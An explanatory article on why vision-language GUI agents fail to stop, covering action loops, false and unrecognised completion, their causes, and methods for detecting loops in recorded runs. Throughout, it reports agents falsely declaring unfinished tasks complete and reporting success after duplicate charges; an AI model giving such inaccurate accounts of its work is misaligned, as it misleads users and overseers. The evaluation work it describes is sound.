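# Failure to stop in vision-language GUI agents: action loops and how to score them

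## How a GUI agent's run proceeds and how it can end

A GUI agent is a program that carries out a user's task on a phone or computer through its graphical user interface, the buttons, menus and text fields that people use. At each step, a vision-language model (a neural network that processes images and text and produces text) takes a screenshot as input and selects a tap, click, swipe or text to type. OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use tool are commercial examples. Researchers compare these agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded.

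Vision-language GUI agents struggle to stop at the right time. An agent may repeat an action that achieves nothing, or continue after the task is done, until something outside the agent ends the run. It may also report success when the task is only half finished. A benchmark has to score each of these endings, and the scores it chooses can change which agent looks reliable.

A run is one attempt at one task. It consists of steps, and each step is one cycle of reading the screen, choosing an action and carrying it out. The harness is the program around the model. It gives the model screenshots, executes the actions the model chooses, and ends any run that reaches a step limit. An exit is the agent's own decision to end the run.

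### One text message, step by step

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. One task is to send a text message with a given wording to a given number in the app Simple SMS Messenger. The paper also presents an agent, M3A, and describes its cycle in enough detail to follow.

At each step, M3A's model receives a screenshot with a numbered box around each element on the screen. The prompt also contains the user's instruction, the list of allowed actions, some general advice on operating a phone, and a history of earlier steps. The model replies with its reasoning and a single action in JSON, such as `{"action_type": "click", "index": 4}`. The harness turns this into a command to the phone and takes a new screenshot. M3A then calls the model again to compare the screen before and after the action and write a short summary of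 what the action was for, whether it worked, and what to try next. M3A adds this summary to the history. *MobiAgent* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler prompt with the task, the past actions, the current screenshot, and a list of five actions, including "done".

A clean run of the text-message task might look like this (the details are illustrative):

| Step | What the screenshot shows | Action the model returns | What the history then records |
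|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home screen | Open Simple SMS Messenger | App open, list of conversations visible |
| 2 | List of conversations | Click the new-conversation button | Number field appeared |
| 3 | Empty number field | Type the number | Number entered |
| 4 | Number in the field | Press Enter | Empty conversation opened |
| 5 | Empty conversation | Type the message | Text in the message field |
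| 6 | Text in the message field | Click the send button | Message appears in the conversation |
| 7 | Sent message | Status: complete | Run over |

M3A chooses each action from a menu of click, long press, type text, press Enter, scroll, go home, go back, open an app, wait, answer and status. The status action marks the task as in progress, complete or infeasible. The model must therefore choose to declare the task done, just as it chooses to scroll. The phone doesn't signal when the task is finished, so if the model scrolls instead, the run continues to another step.

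For tasks that ask a question, giving the answer is also a separate action from exiting, so an agent can answer correctly without exiting. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), which analyses agent failures more generally, calls it a "termination miss" when an agent produces its final answer and then keeps reasoning or calling tools.

The benchmark checks the result separately by searching the phone's message database for a message with the right number and text. The model sees only screenshots when it decides to stop, so its decision may not match what the database contains.

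A step can also leave the screen unchanged. *GUI-Reflection* (2025) gives examples such as scrolling down at the bottom of a page, clicking a field's label instead of the field, and typing before activating the field. If the number field had been inactive at step 3, the next screenshot would have looked the same as the last one, and the model would have had to choose its next action from the same screen with one more line of history.

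The screen does not always wait for the agent, although the table makes it look that way. Android may take a moment to show the effect of an action, so Rawles and colleagues let the harness wait until the screen settles, but some screens never do. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) points out that evaluations usually treat the interface as if it waited for the agent, whereas a live screen can change between the screenshot and the tap. In its tests on changing screens, one model's success rate rose from 0% to 69% when a correction updated the target's position before the action was sent. In the record of a run, an action that missed because the screen changed can look like an ordinary mistake by the agent.

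### The ways a run can end

To classify an ending, an evaluator needs to know who ended the run and whether the task was complete at that point. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,080 tasks in 80 Chinese phone apps, sorts runs this way. Its harness repeats the cycle until the agent issues a "Complete" action or the steps run out, then checks the run against the task's success conditions. It has no separate category for an agent that gives up and says so. Agents do sometimes report giving up, for example in the runs that Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected for *Are We There Yet?* from eight blind computer users, who gave an agent 1,258 commands over three weeks of ordinary desktop work. A third source of examples is *VLAA-GUI* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of Linux desktop tasks.

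In the table below, a source's name marks an example from a published run or task; the others are made up.

| Ending | Who ends the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct completion | Agent | The message is in the phone's database and the agent reports "complete". |
| False completion | Agent | Asked to make a slide number red, the agent edits one master slide (a template for other slides) and declares the task done. The number is still grey and the file unsaved. A second model caught this claim and sent the agent back to work (Han and colleagues). |
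| Justified failure report | Agent | The task is to make Python 4 the default interpreter (Han and colleagues). No Python 4 exists, and the agent reports this. |
| Unjustified failure report | Agent | Asked for custom margins in Word, the agent reports that Word has no matching option. It has one (Kodandaram and colleagues). |
| Cut-off, task achieved (unrecognised completion) | Harness | The message has gone out, but the agent scrolls through the conversation until the step limit. |
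| Cut-off, task not achieved | Harness | The agent scrolls endlessly for something it never finds, until the step limit (Rawles and colleagues). |
| Technical error | A fault | The network drops or the app crashes in the middle of the run. |

The two cut-offs together make up failure to exit, in which the run ends only because the harness stops it. Names vary between papers. Wu and colleagues call false completion "Early Termination" and unrecognised completion "Overdue Termination", while SPA-Bench, an older phone benchmark, calls them "premature" and "overdue".

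Real runs do not always fit the rows. In one Excel run from Kodandaram and colleagues, the agent created the new sheet the user wanted but did not signal that it was done. It kept pressing the new-sheet control and added several sheets that nobody had asked for. *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System* (2025) describes how an agent told to turn on Bluetooth may keep tapping the switch, turning it on and off. If the harness cuts off such a run and then inspects the phone, the verdict depends on whether the number of taps was odd or even. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether "task achieved" means achieved at some point or achieved at the end.

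Some technical errors are the agent's fault. Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in which an app malfunctioned or the network failed, which seems fair to the agent. But when the model produces a malformed reply, repeating the run until one works would hide a defect in the agent. *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026), a study of conversational assistants, lists a format error as its own type of ending, separate from running out of turns.

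How common each ending is depends heavily on the agent and the task. On the 310 basic tasks of Wu and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model trained for GUI work, completed 61% correctly and falsely declared 17% complete. It completed another 2% without recognising that it had, and in the remaining 19% it neither completed the task nor issued a "Complete" action. On 60 long tasks, each needing at least 20 steps, that last group grew to 57%.

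Mobile-Agent-V2, another agent in the same comparison, shows why cut-offs alone are a poor measure. It ended every run by declaring the task complete, and that declaration was false on 54% of the basic tasks and 97% of the long ones. Because it never reached the step limit, a count of failures to exit would include none of these errors.

Those agents are fairly weak by current standards, but stronger ones still tend towards false completion. In tests by Han and colleagues, about 86% of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 92% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 involved a false completion, even though a second model checked each claim of completion before the run could end.

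### Looping is not the same as failing to exit

A loop is a repeated action, or a repeated short sequence of actions, that makes no progress on the task. Loops happen during a run, while failure to exit is a way for the run to end, and either can occur without the other. People often treat them as one problem, understandably, since an agent that never leaves a loop will hit the step limit. Wu and colleagues also report that unrecognised completion typically goes together with an action loop.

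An agent can loop and then recover. Han and colleagues found loops in 10.6% of 361 runs with Gemini 3 Flash, or about 38. By their published rates, at most about 25 of those failed, so a dozen or so must have escaped the loop and finished the task.

An agent can also loop and then falsely declare success. Among the failed runs of the full system with the same model, 86.2% had a false completion and 16.2% had a loop, so at least 2.4% had both. A list of endings shows such a run only as a false completion, and somebody has to read the steps to find the loop.

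Finally, an agent can run out of steps while still making progress. The same system with Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 43% of tasks with a limit of 15 steps, 63% with 50 and 69% with 100. These were separate sets of runs, so chance plays some part, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 20 points. Many of the runs that stopped at step 15 were probably unfinished. The step limit therefore causes some failures to exit, and limits vary considerably. Rawles and colleagues typically allow twice the steps a human needs, and Wu and colleagues three times.

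Published categories sometimes group stopping too early with failing to stop. Kodandaram and colleagues found "termination failures" in 19% of the attempts that got part of the way, across five models. Their category covers stopping too early, carrying on without meaningful change, and repeating the same action. The figure suggests that agents often misjudge when to stop, but evaluators can't use it to determine whether agents stopped too early or went on too long.

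### What it costs the user

The most obvious drawback for the user is the wait. M3A, running on 2024 models, took 3.9 minutes per task on average, and Rawles and colleagues reported that their agents took about three times as long as humans. A run that reaches the limit takes even longer and may leave the user with no result.

Longer runs also cost more. On 60 OSWorld tasks, a basic version of the agent built by Han and colleagues averaged 16.8 actions and at least $0.14 in model fees per task. At that rate, a run that used all 100 of its steps would cost about six times as much, or more than 80 cents, which adds up for a company that runs thousands of tasks.

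Repeated side effects may be worse, because ending the run does not undo them. An agent that fails to recognise that a message has been sent may send it again. The extra Excel sheets are a harmless example of the same problem. Most measurements of this come from agents that act through software commands, without a screen. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) made such commands time out or fail in a simulated environment and counted duplicated actions, such as second charges and repeated announcements. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the user would have had no warning.

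Stronger models seem to repeat themselves less. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) also tested agents under faults and counted repeats that took effect a second time, such as a second payment. Its figures imply that this happened in roughly 4% of runs for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29% for GLM-5. Both studies concern retries after a fault, so their rates do not carry over to a GUI agent that simply misses the end of its task. However, a second payment costs the user as much whether a lost network reply or a misread screenshot caused it.

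## Why agents repeat actions that achieve nothing

Loops have several causes, which can look alike from the outside because the agent clicks, nothing useful happens, and it clicks again. The fault may lie in the model, in what the harness puts into the prompt, or in the app, and a single run can have more than one cause. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who read failed runs and explained them afterwards, which is a good way to describe what happened but rarely proves why it happened.

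### The same input gives the same output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same prompt should produce the same reply.

Take an agent with no memory, whose prompt contains only the user's instruction g and the current screenshot. Let s be the state of the phone, O(s) the screenshot in that state, and f the model at temperature 0. The agent's action is then

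a = f(g, O(s)).

If T(s, a) is the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, one full step of the run turns s into

F(s) = T(s, f(g, O(s))).

When the chosen action has no effect, F(s) = s, so s is a fixed point of F. The next screenshot is the same, so the agent chooses the same action again, and this repeats until the step limit. Longer loops work the same way. If two steps return the phone to its earlier state, so that F(F(s)) = s, the agent alternates between two states until the limit.

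*MobiFlow* (2026), a benchmark of 240 tasks in 20 phone apps, models an app as a machine with a finite number of states in which each action always has the same result. If that is accurate, a memoryless agent at temperature 0 either exits or eventually returns to a state it has already visited, then repeats the actions it took from there.

Most agents do have a history in the prompt, so the action becomes a = f(g, h, O(s)), where h is the record of earlier steps. Since h grows with every step, the prompt changes even when the screenshot doesn't, and the model is no longer forced to repeat its action. It still can, because f can give the same action for many different prompts.

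The fixed point can also return if the harness keeps only the most recent steps. *CutVerse* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 186 tasks in video and image editing software, with a prompt that held the last five screenshots and actions. If such an agent takes the same useless action five times and describes it in the same words each time, its history consists of five identical entries. If the model then picks that action a sixth time, the seventh prompt is identical to the sixth, and the agent is stuck again. Even a step counter in the prompt would break the exact match, although the model could still ignore it.

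Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, point out that models vary somewhat even at temperature 0, and that live websites change between visits, for example by showing a different advertisement. This variation can break a loop, but a little randomness doesn't help much when the model strongly prefers one action. If the model picks a useless action with a probability of 99% at every step, it still has a 67% chance of picking it 40 times in a row.

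Telling the agent not to repeat itself doesn't reliably help either. Chung and colleagues' prompt included the full history, a rule that the next action should differ from the last, and advice on breaking out of loops. Some agents tried something else after a few attempts, but in most cases an agent that had started to loop retried the same action until it ran out of steps.

### Repeated text makes further repetition more likely

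A history of failed attempts can hurt a model as well as help it. The evidence goes back to *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), in which Xu, Liu and colleagues studied why language models get stuck repeating a sentence. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles and collected 3,000 test sentences: 1,000 from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 made of randomly chosen words. They fed the model each sentence 100 times in a row and measured the probability it assigned to each word in each repetition.

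After one earlier occurrence, more than 90% of the words were more probable than they were the first time. The probabilities rose with further repetitions, then levelled off. This happened even with the random words, which were predictable only from their earlier occurrences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a shortcut, such as copying "oranges" after "I love" because "oranges" followed "I love" earlier in the text. They call the result a self-reinforcement effect.

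The effect was stronger for sentences that the model already considered probable. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially likely to get stuck repeating its own output. In the human-written Wikipedia text used for training, only about 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

That model is small and old, but much newer ones have the same weakness. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer, on problems from a school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the larger model it was trained to imitate.

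*Circular Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the earlier text influences the next token. In the reasoning models it examined, attention concentrated on the very beginning of the text and on the most recent part. Once repetitions fill the recent part, they receive more attention than usual, and the model assigns a higher probability to producing them again.

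Self-reinforcement is a better explanation for why a loop continues than for why it starts. Pipis and colleagues describe it as a catalyst that adds to other causes, mainly things the model failed to learn in training. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops in their tests, but the smaller models still wrote much longer answers than the larger one, so Pipis and colleagues regard raising it as a stopgap.

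All three studies are about text, so applying them to GUI agents is an inference. It is reasonable because the underlying models are of the same kind and every failed attempt adds another similar line to the history. Any of three differences could weaken the effect, though. Screenshots or other text may separate the repeated lines in an agent's prompt, the model starts a new reply at each step instead of continuing one long text, and some harnesses, including M3A's, record whether each action worked. The experiment by Xu and colleagues would be easy to adapt to GUI agents by keeping the screen fixed, varying how often a failed action appears in the history, and measuring how often the model chooses it again.

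### The model misreads the screen

An agent can miss a change that its action made. In editing software, some actions alter the project without obviously changing the screen. Hu and colleagues found that agents then tended to keep repeating the same command, a pattern they label "Vision No Change". This resembles the fixed point, except that the project may be changing with every click while the screenshot stays the same.

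In a related run from the same benchmark, the agent was looking at a zoomed-in part of a video timeline, so some clips were out of view. It treated them as missing and dragged them in again, which left duplicates in the project.

The opposite error is to assume a change that did not happen. In the *MobiFlow* tests, models trained for GUI work sometimes made a wrong move that failed to open the next page, then continued as if it were open, trying to use buttons that weren't there. *MobiFlow* doesn't report how often this led to a loop, but an action aimed at a missing button will often leave the screen unchanged.

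Models also misread small details. Search boxes often show a suggested search in pale text, and *MobiFlow* reports that models frequently mistook this for text the user had typed, then tried to clear it. There is nothing to clear, so the box may look the same afterwards, which could start a loop.

An agent that misreads the screen can stop too early instead of looping. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to play an online video in the media player VLC. It opened the right window and entered the address, but its click missed the Play button. The agent treated the video as playing and the task as complete. This mistake led to a false completion because it came at the last step, but it could have led to a series of useless actions if there had been more to do.

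Sometimes the model reads the screen correctly but clicks the wrong place. *MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie et al., 2026) tested agents on materials science software. One agent was supposed to display two spectra together but kept clicking a similar-looking icon, and each click opened a new data grid. By step 40 it had 19 grids. The screen changed every time, so a check for identical screenshots would have missed this loop.

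### The model has no better action to offer

An agent may also see the screen correctly and still loop because the model doesn't come up with anything else to try. In an example from *MatToolBench*, the agent had to open a file in a subfolder through the import window of Materials Studio, a molecular modelling program. It got no further than the Desktop folder, where it clicked alternately on two neighbouring entries in the side panel. The screens at steps 45 and 49 were identical, with the file-name field still empty, and the run ended at the 50-step limit.

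A person in this position might type the file's location into the empty field. The benchmark's prompts recommend this for two other programs, but their only startup advice for Materials Studio is to maximise the window. The agent may therefore have lacked this piece of practical knowledge, although one run can't confirm it.

Pipis and colleagues show mathematically how a model can come to prefer a useless action that it knows well over a useful one that it finds hard to identify. Suppose there are n situations, each with its own correct action, and the model can't tell the situations apart. In the training examples, the correct action appears with probability 1 − p, and an easy action that leads back to the start appears with probability p. The best the model can do, by the usual measure of fit to the training data, is to give the easy action probability p and divide the rest equally among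 the n correct actions:

probability of each correct action = (1 − p) / n.

Suppose the training examples take the easy action, going back to the start, 30% of the time and split the other 70% evenly among five correct actions. Each correct action then gets only 14%, so a model that learns these proportions goes back to the start every time at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely action. Pipis and colleagues trained small models on a path-finding puzzle with these proportions, and the models looped heavily at low temperatures.

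By analogy, a GUI agent might keep opening a familiar menu because it can't tell which of a dozen unlabelled icons to click. This would also explain why harder tasks cause more loops. In the mathematics tests, one small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest.

Another of their experiments helps to show whether a model loops because it can't find a next step or because repeated text makes further repetition more likely. They took a response in which the small model was about to enter its final loop, and had the larger model continue from that point. Although the small model had already restated the same fact several times, the larger one made substantial progress, so the text so far did not make the loop inevitable, at least in this example.

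An agent that lacks a strategy may get stuck in a loop even if its actions vary. *COCOABENCH* (2026) tested agents on 153 tasks that combine web browsing, images and programming. Its definition of an infinite loop includes "repetition", in which the agent sends the same action despite getting the same error each time, and "exhaustion", in which it keeps adjusting the details of a plan that can't work. One agent had to solve a nonogram, a grid puzzle with number clues along the edges. It spent all 51 of its turns making slightly different crops of the image and reading them, and never began to solve the puzzle.

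### The history is too long or too short

Long histories are a commonly suspected cause of repeated actions. To test their effect, Chung and colleagues took 56 web tasks that agents could already complete and split each into two parts, the second of which depended on the first. For example, an agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport". They inserted records of unrelated tasks between the two parts until the prompt contained 25,000 to 150,000 tokens.

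This sharply lowered the agents' success rates. GPT-4.1's fell from 44% without the unrelated tasks to 3% at 150,000 tokens. Loops accounted for 44% of GPT-4.1's runs and 17% of Claude 3.7's, but the mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history grew longer. The study is therefore good evidence that cluttered histories make agents fail, but weaker evidence that length itself makes them loop.

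Besides adding length, the experiment started the second part on an unrelated website, so each agent had to find its way back. Agents that failed usually continued with the last of the inserted tasks. One agent got stuck in a loop while doing this. With an extra step that summarised only what mattered for the current task, it returned to the right task and finished it. Losing track of the goal may explain some of these loops better than the number of tokens does.

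Shortening an agent's history can also cause loops. One agent in *COCOABENCH* had to compare drug trial results across 47 research papers. When the agent's history outgrew the available space, the harness dropped the earliest findings. The agent noticed that results were missing and fetched them again, which pushed out others. It was still repeating this cycle when the run stopped at turn 71.

Giving the model more screenshots is not a simple solution either. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld, with and without full screenshots from relevant earlier runs. A second model labelled the errors and could give a run several labels.

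| | Without earlier screenshots | With full earlier screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 18.3% | 20.4% |
| Misunderstood the task, the next step or the result of an action | 82.6% | 75.0% |
| Misread the state of the screen | 73.1% | 69.6% |
| Missed an operation hidden in a menu or behind a shortcut | 67.1% | 78.8% |
| Aimed at the right target but missed it | 27.5% | 36.1% |

The screenshots helped the model understand its situation but made it worse at finding hidden commands and hitting its targets. When Choi and colleagues instead supplied small image crops that matched the current part of the task, along with examples of how to recover from mistakes, the success rate rose to 27.2%. They did not count loops, so the effect on loops is unknown, but the results suggest that a harness should be selective about what it adds to the prompt.

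### The model does not recognise that the task is done

If the task is already complete and the agent takes an action that has no effect, it can get stuck at a fixed point at the goal. An action that does have an effect can undo or repeat the completed work, as with the extra Excel sheets.

This mistake is more likely when a task's result barely shows on the screen. A sent message appears in the conversation, but a changed setting or a saved file may leave little trace. If the last action of a task fits the "Vision No Change" pattern, the agent has no obvious sign that it can stop. The model may also misunderstand what counts as success, which Choi and colleagues include among the errors in the second row of the table above.

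Published examples of agents stopping too early are easier to find. In *MatToolBench*, an agent had to import a spectrum and switch on a particular display mode. The "Display Modes" tab is highlighted by default, and the agent took the highlight as proof that it had finished. It declared the task done after six steps, without importing anything. For six of the seven models, between 35% and 79% of the desktop runs that the agent declared complete had failed.

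Models can thus both stop too early and fail to stop because they are bad at judging from a screenshot whether a task is complete. Making them more willing to stop would not improve that judgement. They would probably stop correctly in some runs where they now fail to recognise that the task is complete, but they would also stop in some runs where it is still unfinished.

### The environment traps the agent

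Some loops begin with an obstacle that would also slow down a person. JADE, a program in *MatToolBench* for analysing X-ray data, starts with a file window already open. The window looks like the place to load the task's data but accepts only reference patterns, and an agent that tries to load its own file there gets stuck. The benchmark's normal prompt warns about this. When Wu, Xie and colleagues removed the prompt's advice on using the software, one model's success rate on the JADE tasks fell from 25% to 5%. They attribute the failures mainly to obstacles of this kind.

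In another JADE task, the agent completed its analysis and then tried to print the report to a PDF file, but the test machine had no printer installed. *MatToolBench* classes this as a gap in the agent's knowledge. The missing printer is arguably just as much a defect of the test machine, and an agent that kept pressing Print would not be solely responsible for the loop.

*COCOABENCH* also counts a loop caused by a broken tool as the agent's failure, on the grounds that the agent should have noticed the problem and reported it. That is a fair standard for judging how an agent copes with faults, but an evaluator who wants to find out what to repair needs to record the broken tool separately.

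A benchmark can create loops that the real app would not. *MobiFlow* builds its test environment from recorded screens. If an agent takes an action the recordings don't cover, the environment may show a blank page, show a message, or leave the screen unchanged. In the real app, the same wrong tap might have opened another page and given the agent new information. Every unchanged screen is a possible fixed point, so loop rates from recorded environments may not match those on a live phone.

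Pop-ups and advertisements can interfere with agents too. *MobiFlow* has a separate set of tasks with these interruptions, on which GPT-5 got 47% of the way to the goal on average, compared with 63% on the basic tasks. The two sets contain different tasks and the benchmark did not count loops, so the lower score is only weak evidence about repetition.

These obstacles were accidents or ordinary nuisances, but someone could also create one deliberately. Whoever controls a web page controls much of what the model sees, and could use that to keep an agent busy without progress. This possibility follows from the mechanisms above, but none of the GUI benchmarks discussed here measured how well such an attack would work.

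### Telling the causes apart

A recording alone is often consistent with several explanations of a loop. Saving the device state and the full prompt at the point where the loop begins lets an evaluator restart the run from there and change one thing at a time. The tests below, which follow from the mechanisms above, each need several repetitions because a single restart may escape the loop by chance.

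| What the run shows | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The same action on the same screen, in the same words | A fixed point, possibly strengthened by repeated text | Vary the number of failed attempts in the history. If the action becomes more likely as they increase, repetition is feeding itself. If not, the model simply prefers that action. |
| The same action on the same screen, but files or settings change | The model misses an effect that is hard to see | Add a line to the prompt that states what changed, and see whether the agent moves on. |
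| The agent describes a page that is not open | The model assumes that a failed action worked | Show the model only the screenshot and ask what is open. A correct answer points to the history as the source of the error, a wrong one to poor reading of the image. |
| Clicks land beside the target or open unwanted windows | Poor aim | Carry out the intended click for the agent and let it continue. |
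| The agent alternates between a few actions, or keeps adjusting details | No better strategy | Add a one-sentence hint, or let a stronger model take over from the same point. |
| The agent fetches the same information again or works on an old task | Lost or cluttered history | Restart from the same screen with a short, correct summary. |
| The agent carries on although the result is already there | Unrecognised completion | Check the app's data at the first repeated action, then tell the agent that the task is complete and see whether it exits. |
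| No action seems to have any effect | A broken control, a blocking window or a fault in the test environment | Have a person attempt the task from the same state. |

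## Finding and counting loops in recorded runs

The tests above start where a loop begins, so an evaluator first has to find that point, often in hundreds of recorded runs. A short program can check whether an agent repeats itself, but checking whether the repetition makes progress is harder because that depends on the task. Published rules for detecting loops differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

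The recording should contain each action in full, with its coordinates or typed text, and screenshots from before and after it. The second screenshot should come after the screen has settled, or a slow page will look like a failed action.

### An example run

In this invented run, the task is to set a 30-minute sleep timer in a music app.

| Step | Action | Screen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap "Settings" | Top of the settings list |
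| 2 | Swipe up | Further down the list |
| 3 | Swipe up | Further down the list |
| 4 | Swipe up | End of the list, with "Sleep timer" |
| 5 | Tap "Sleep timer" | "Loading" |
| 6 | Wait | "Loading" |
| 7 | Wait | Timer page, advert A |
| 8 | Tap "30 minutes" | Timer page, advert A |
| 9 | Tap "30 minutes" | Timer page, advert B |
| 10 | Tap "30 minutes" | Timer page, advert B |
| 11 | Go back | End of the list |
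| 12 | Tap "Sleep timer" | Timer page, advert B |
| 13 | Go back | End of the list |
| 14 | Tap "Sleep timer" | Timer page, advert C |
| 15 | Declare the task complete | Run over |

The "30 minutes" option is grey until the user turns on a switch on the same page, but the agent never does. Most people would say the run went wrong from step 8 to step 14, with three useless taps and then two trips out of the page and back. The scrolling and waiting before that were fine.

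### Identical consecutive actions

The simplest rule flags every step that repeats the action before it, which requires only a log of actions, not screenshots. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) applied this rule to three small open models on OSWorld, and it flagged 32% of steps for Qwen3-VL-8B, 30% for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B and 7% for OpenCUA-7B. OpenCUA-7B repeated actions least but also had the lowest success rate, 27% against 33% and 35% for the other two, because it more often marked unfinished tasks as done.

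In the example, the rule flags steps 3, 4, 7, 9 and 10. Three of these flags are wrong, because the swipes and the second wait were useful. The rule also misses the repeated trips in and out of the timer page, because consecutive actions there are always different.

A higher threshold removes some false alarms. Lee and Choi's own loop detector requires three similar actions close together. Two clicks count as similar if they land within 80 pixels of each other, while typed text and key presses must match exactly. When Lee and Choi lowered the threshold to two, the detector's benefit almost disappeared, and they suspect it was interrupting legitimate repetition. Even a threshold of three would flag the third swipe in the example.

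A very high threshold helps find the worst cases. An early example is Invariant Labs' *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (2024), which searched for runs where an agent repeated an action at least 15 times. One agent kept typing "bar near Carnegie Music Hall" into a map's search box. The harness added the new text to the old instead of replacing it, so each attempt made the query worse.

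A second search looked for at least five repeats together with the technical name for a dropdown menu. It led to another fault, which was that the test environment gave the agent no working way to choose from such menus. Invariant Labs fixed both faults, made some other changes and switched to a newer model. Success rose from 30% to 46% on the map tasks and from 24% to 31% on a set of shop administration tasks, but it is unknown how much of that gain came from the loop repairs. Neither search would have found anything in the sleep timer run, which never repeats an action more than three times in a row.

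### Actions with no visible change

Another rule compares the screenshots before and after each action and flags the step if they match. In the example, it flags steps 6, 8 and 10. Step 6 is a false alarm because the page was still loading. Step 9 achieved nothing, like steps 8 and 10, but the rule misses it because the advert changed. A spinning icon or a playing video can hide a stall in the same way.

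The clock in phone screenshots can make otherwise identical screens differ, so an evaluator has to crop it out and preferably mask adverts too. Treating screenshots with small differences as identical is riskier, because a single ticked box may be all the progress a step makes. Some useful actions, such as copying text, may not change the screen at all.

This rule would miss the typing loop found by Invariant Labs, since the text in the box grew with every attempt. It would also miss the trips in and out of the timer page, because each step opens a different page.

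Requiring both a repeated action and an unchanged screen removes the false alarms in the example but leaves only step 10 flagged. The live detector built by Han and colleagues checks for two identical actions in a row that both leave the screen unchanged. If screenshots had to match exactly, that check would find nothing in this run, but the detector also looks for recurring screens and has a separate model review the recent steps.

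*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that also covers repetitions further apart. The paper studies agents that call software tools, and its rule flags a call if the agent has made the same call earlier in the run and received exactly the same result. Applied to screenshots, the rule does not flag the scrolling, but it flags step 10 and step 13, the second return to the settings list. It misses step 14 only because the advert has changed again.

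Even runs that meet this strict rule for looping don't always fail. Across six models, Chen and colleagues found that 59.5% of looping runs failed on average, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops.

### Repeated blocks of steps

To find alternating actions, an evaluator has to compare groups of steps. *Diagnosing with Insights* defines a "step loop" by taking two neighbouring blocks of k steps each. If n_t is step t, the blocks are

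A_t = (n_{t−k}, …, n_{t−1}) and B_t = (n_t, …, n_{t+k−1}).

The run contains a loop if, for some t, block B_t repeats block A_t without observable progress. A language model judges this by comparing the purpose, reasoning, action and outcome of the corresponding steps.

With k = 2 and t = 13, block A is steps 11 and 12 and block B is steps 13 and 14. In both blocks the agent goes back and reopens the timer page, so this is a loop. With k = 1, a good judge would also flag steps 9 and 10, since a new advert is not progress, but would accept the swipes because each revealed more of the list. Counting only the second block of each pair gives four steps: 9, 10, 13 and 14.

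Distinguishing a loop from ordinary repetitive work requires judging whether the agent is making progress. An agent that has to delete five emails may open and delete them one at a time. Its actions form a repeating block, but the inbox gets shorter each time.

The definition misses irregular loops and loops longer than the largest k tested. If the agent had scrolled once between its two trips, the steps would no longer line up. The step-loop check is also slow because the number of model calls grows with the square of the number of candidate blocks. In a timing test on 20 runs, it took about 85 seconds per run, longer than any of the other nine checks in *Diagnosing with Insights*. On the paper's own test set, the full system identified the right type of failure in 42% to 46% of runs and the exact step in 28% to 35%. Those figures cover all ten types of failure, so they are only a rough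 guide to the system's accuracy on loops.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) avoids the problem of alignment by counting how often an agent has taken the same action in the same state, whatever happened in between. The third and any later occurrences count as repeats. If adverts are ignored, this flags steps 10 and 14 in the example. Each action in an alternating loop can reach the threshold separately, so one loop may be counted as two.

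That study used text-based environments, and repeats were again an imperfect sign of failure. The agent completed 24 of the 159 tasks in which it repeated itself by this rule.

### Alignment to a map of the app

The most demanding method starts with a map of the app, in which each node is a screen and each arrow is an action that leads to another screen. *How GUI Agents Fail* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses such maps in GraceBench, a benchmark for phone agents. After each step, an evaluator locates the agent on the map and checks whether it has moved along a valid route to the goal.

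On such a map, the adverts no longer matter. The agent stays on the timer page from step 8 to step 10, then moves between the timer page and the settings list until step 14. If both episodes count in full, seven steps belong to loops, or six if step 8 is treated as a reasonable first attempt. Zhang, Liang and colleagues illustrate a loop with repeated moves between the same two screens, but they don't give an exact rule for where a loop starts.

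The result depends on which screens the map counts as the same. Merging all scroll positions of the settings list makes useful scrolling look like no progress, while keeping every position separate makes an agent that scrolls endlessly through a news feed appear to reach new screens. GraceBench merges screens that differ only in changing content or scroll position, unless the difference matters to the task.

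A map can also be incomplete. An unexpected pop-up may have no node, and a screen can look the same while the data behind it changes, as when an agent adds the same item to a basket twice. Someone has to build and review a map for every app, and probably redo some of it after a redesign.

The rules give these counts for the same run:

| Rule | Steps flagged | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Same action as the step before | 3, 4, 7, 9, 10 | 5 |
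| No visible change | 6, 8, 10 | 3 |
| Same action as the step before and no visible change | 10 | 1 |
| Same action and same result as any earlier step | 10, 13 | 2 |
| Third use of an action on the same screen, ignoring adverts | 10, 14 | 2 |
| Repeated block of one or two steps without progress | 9, 10, 13, 14 | 4 |
| Map of the app, counting whole episodes | 8–14 | 7 |

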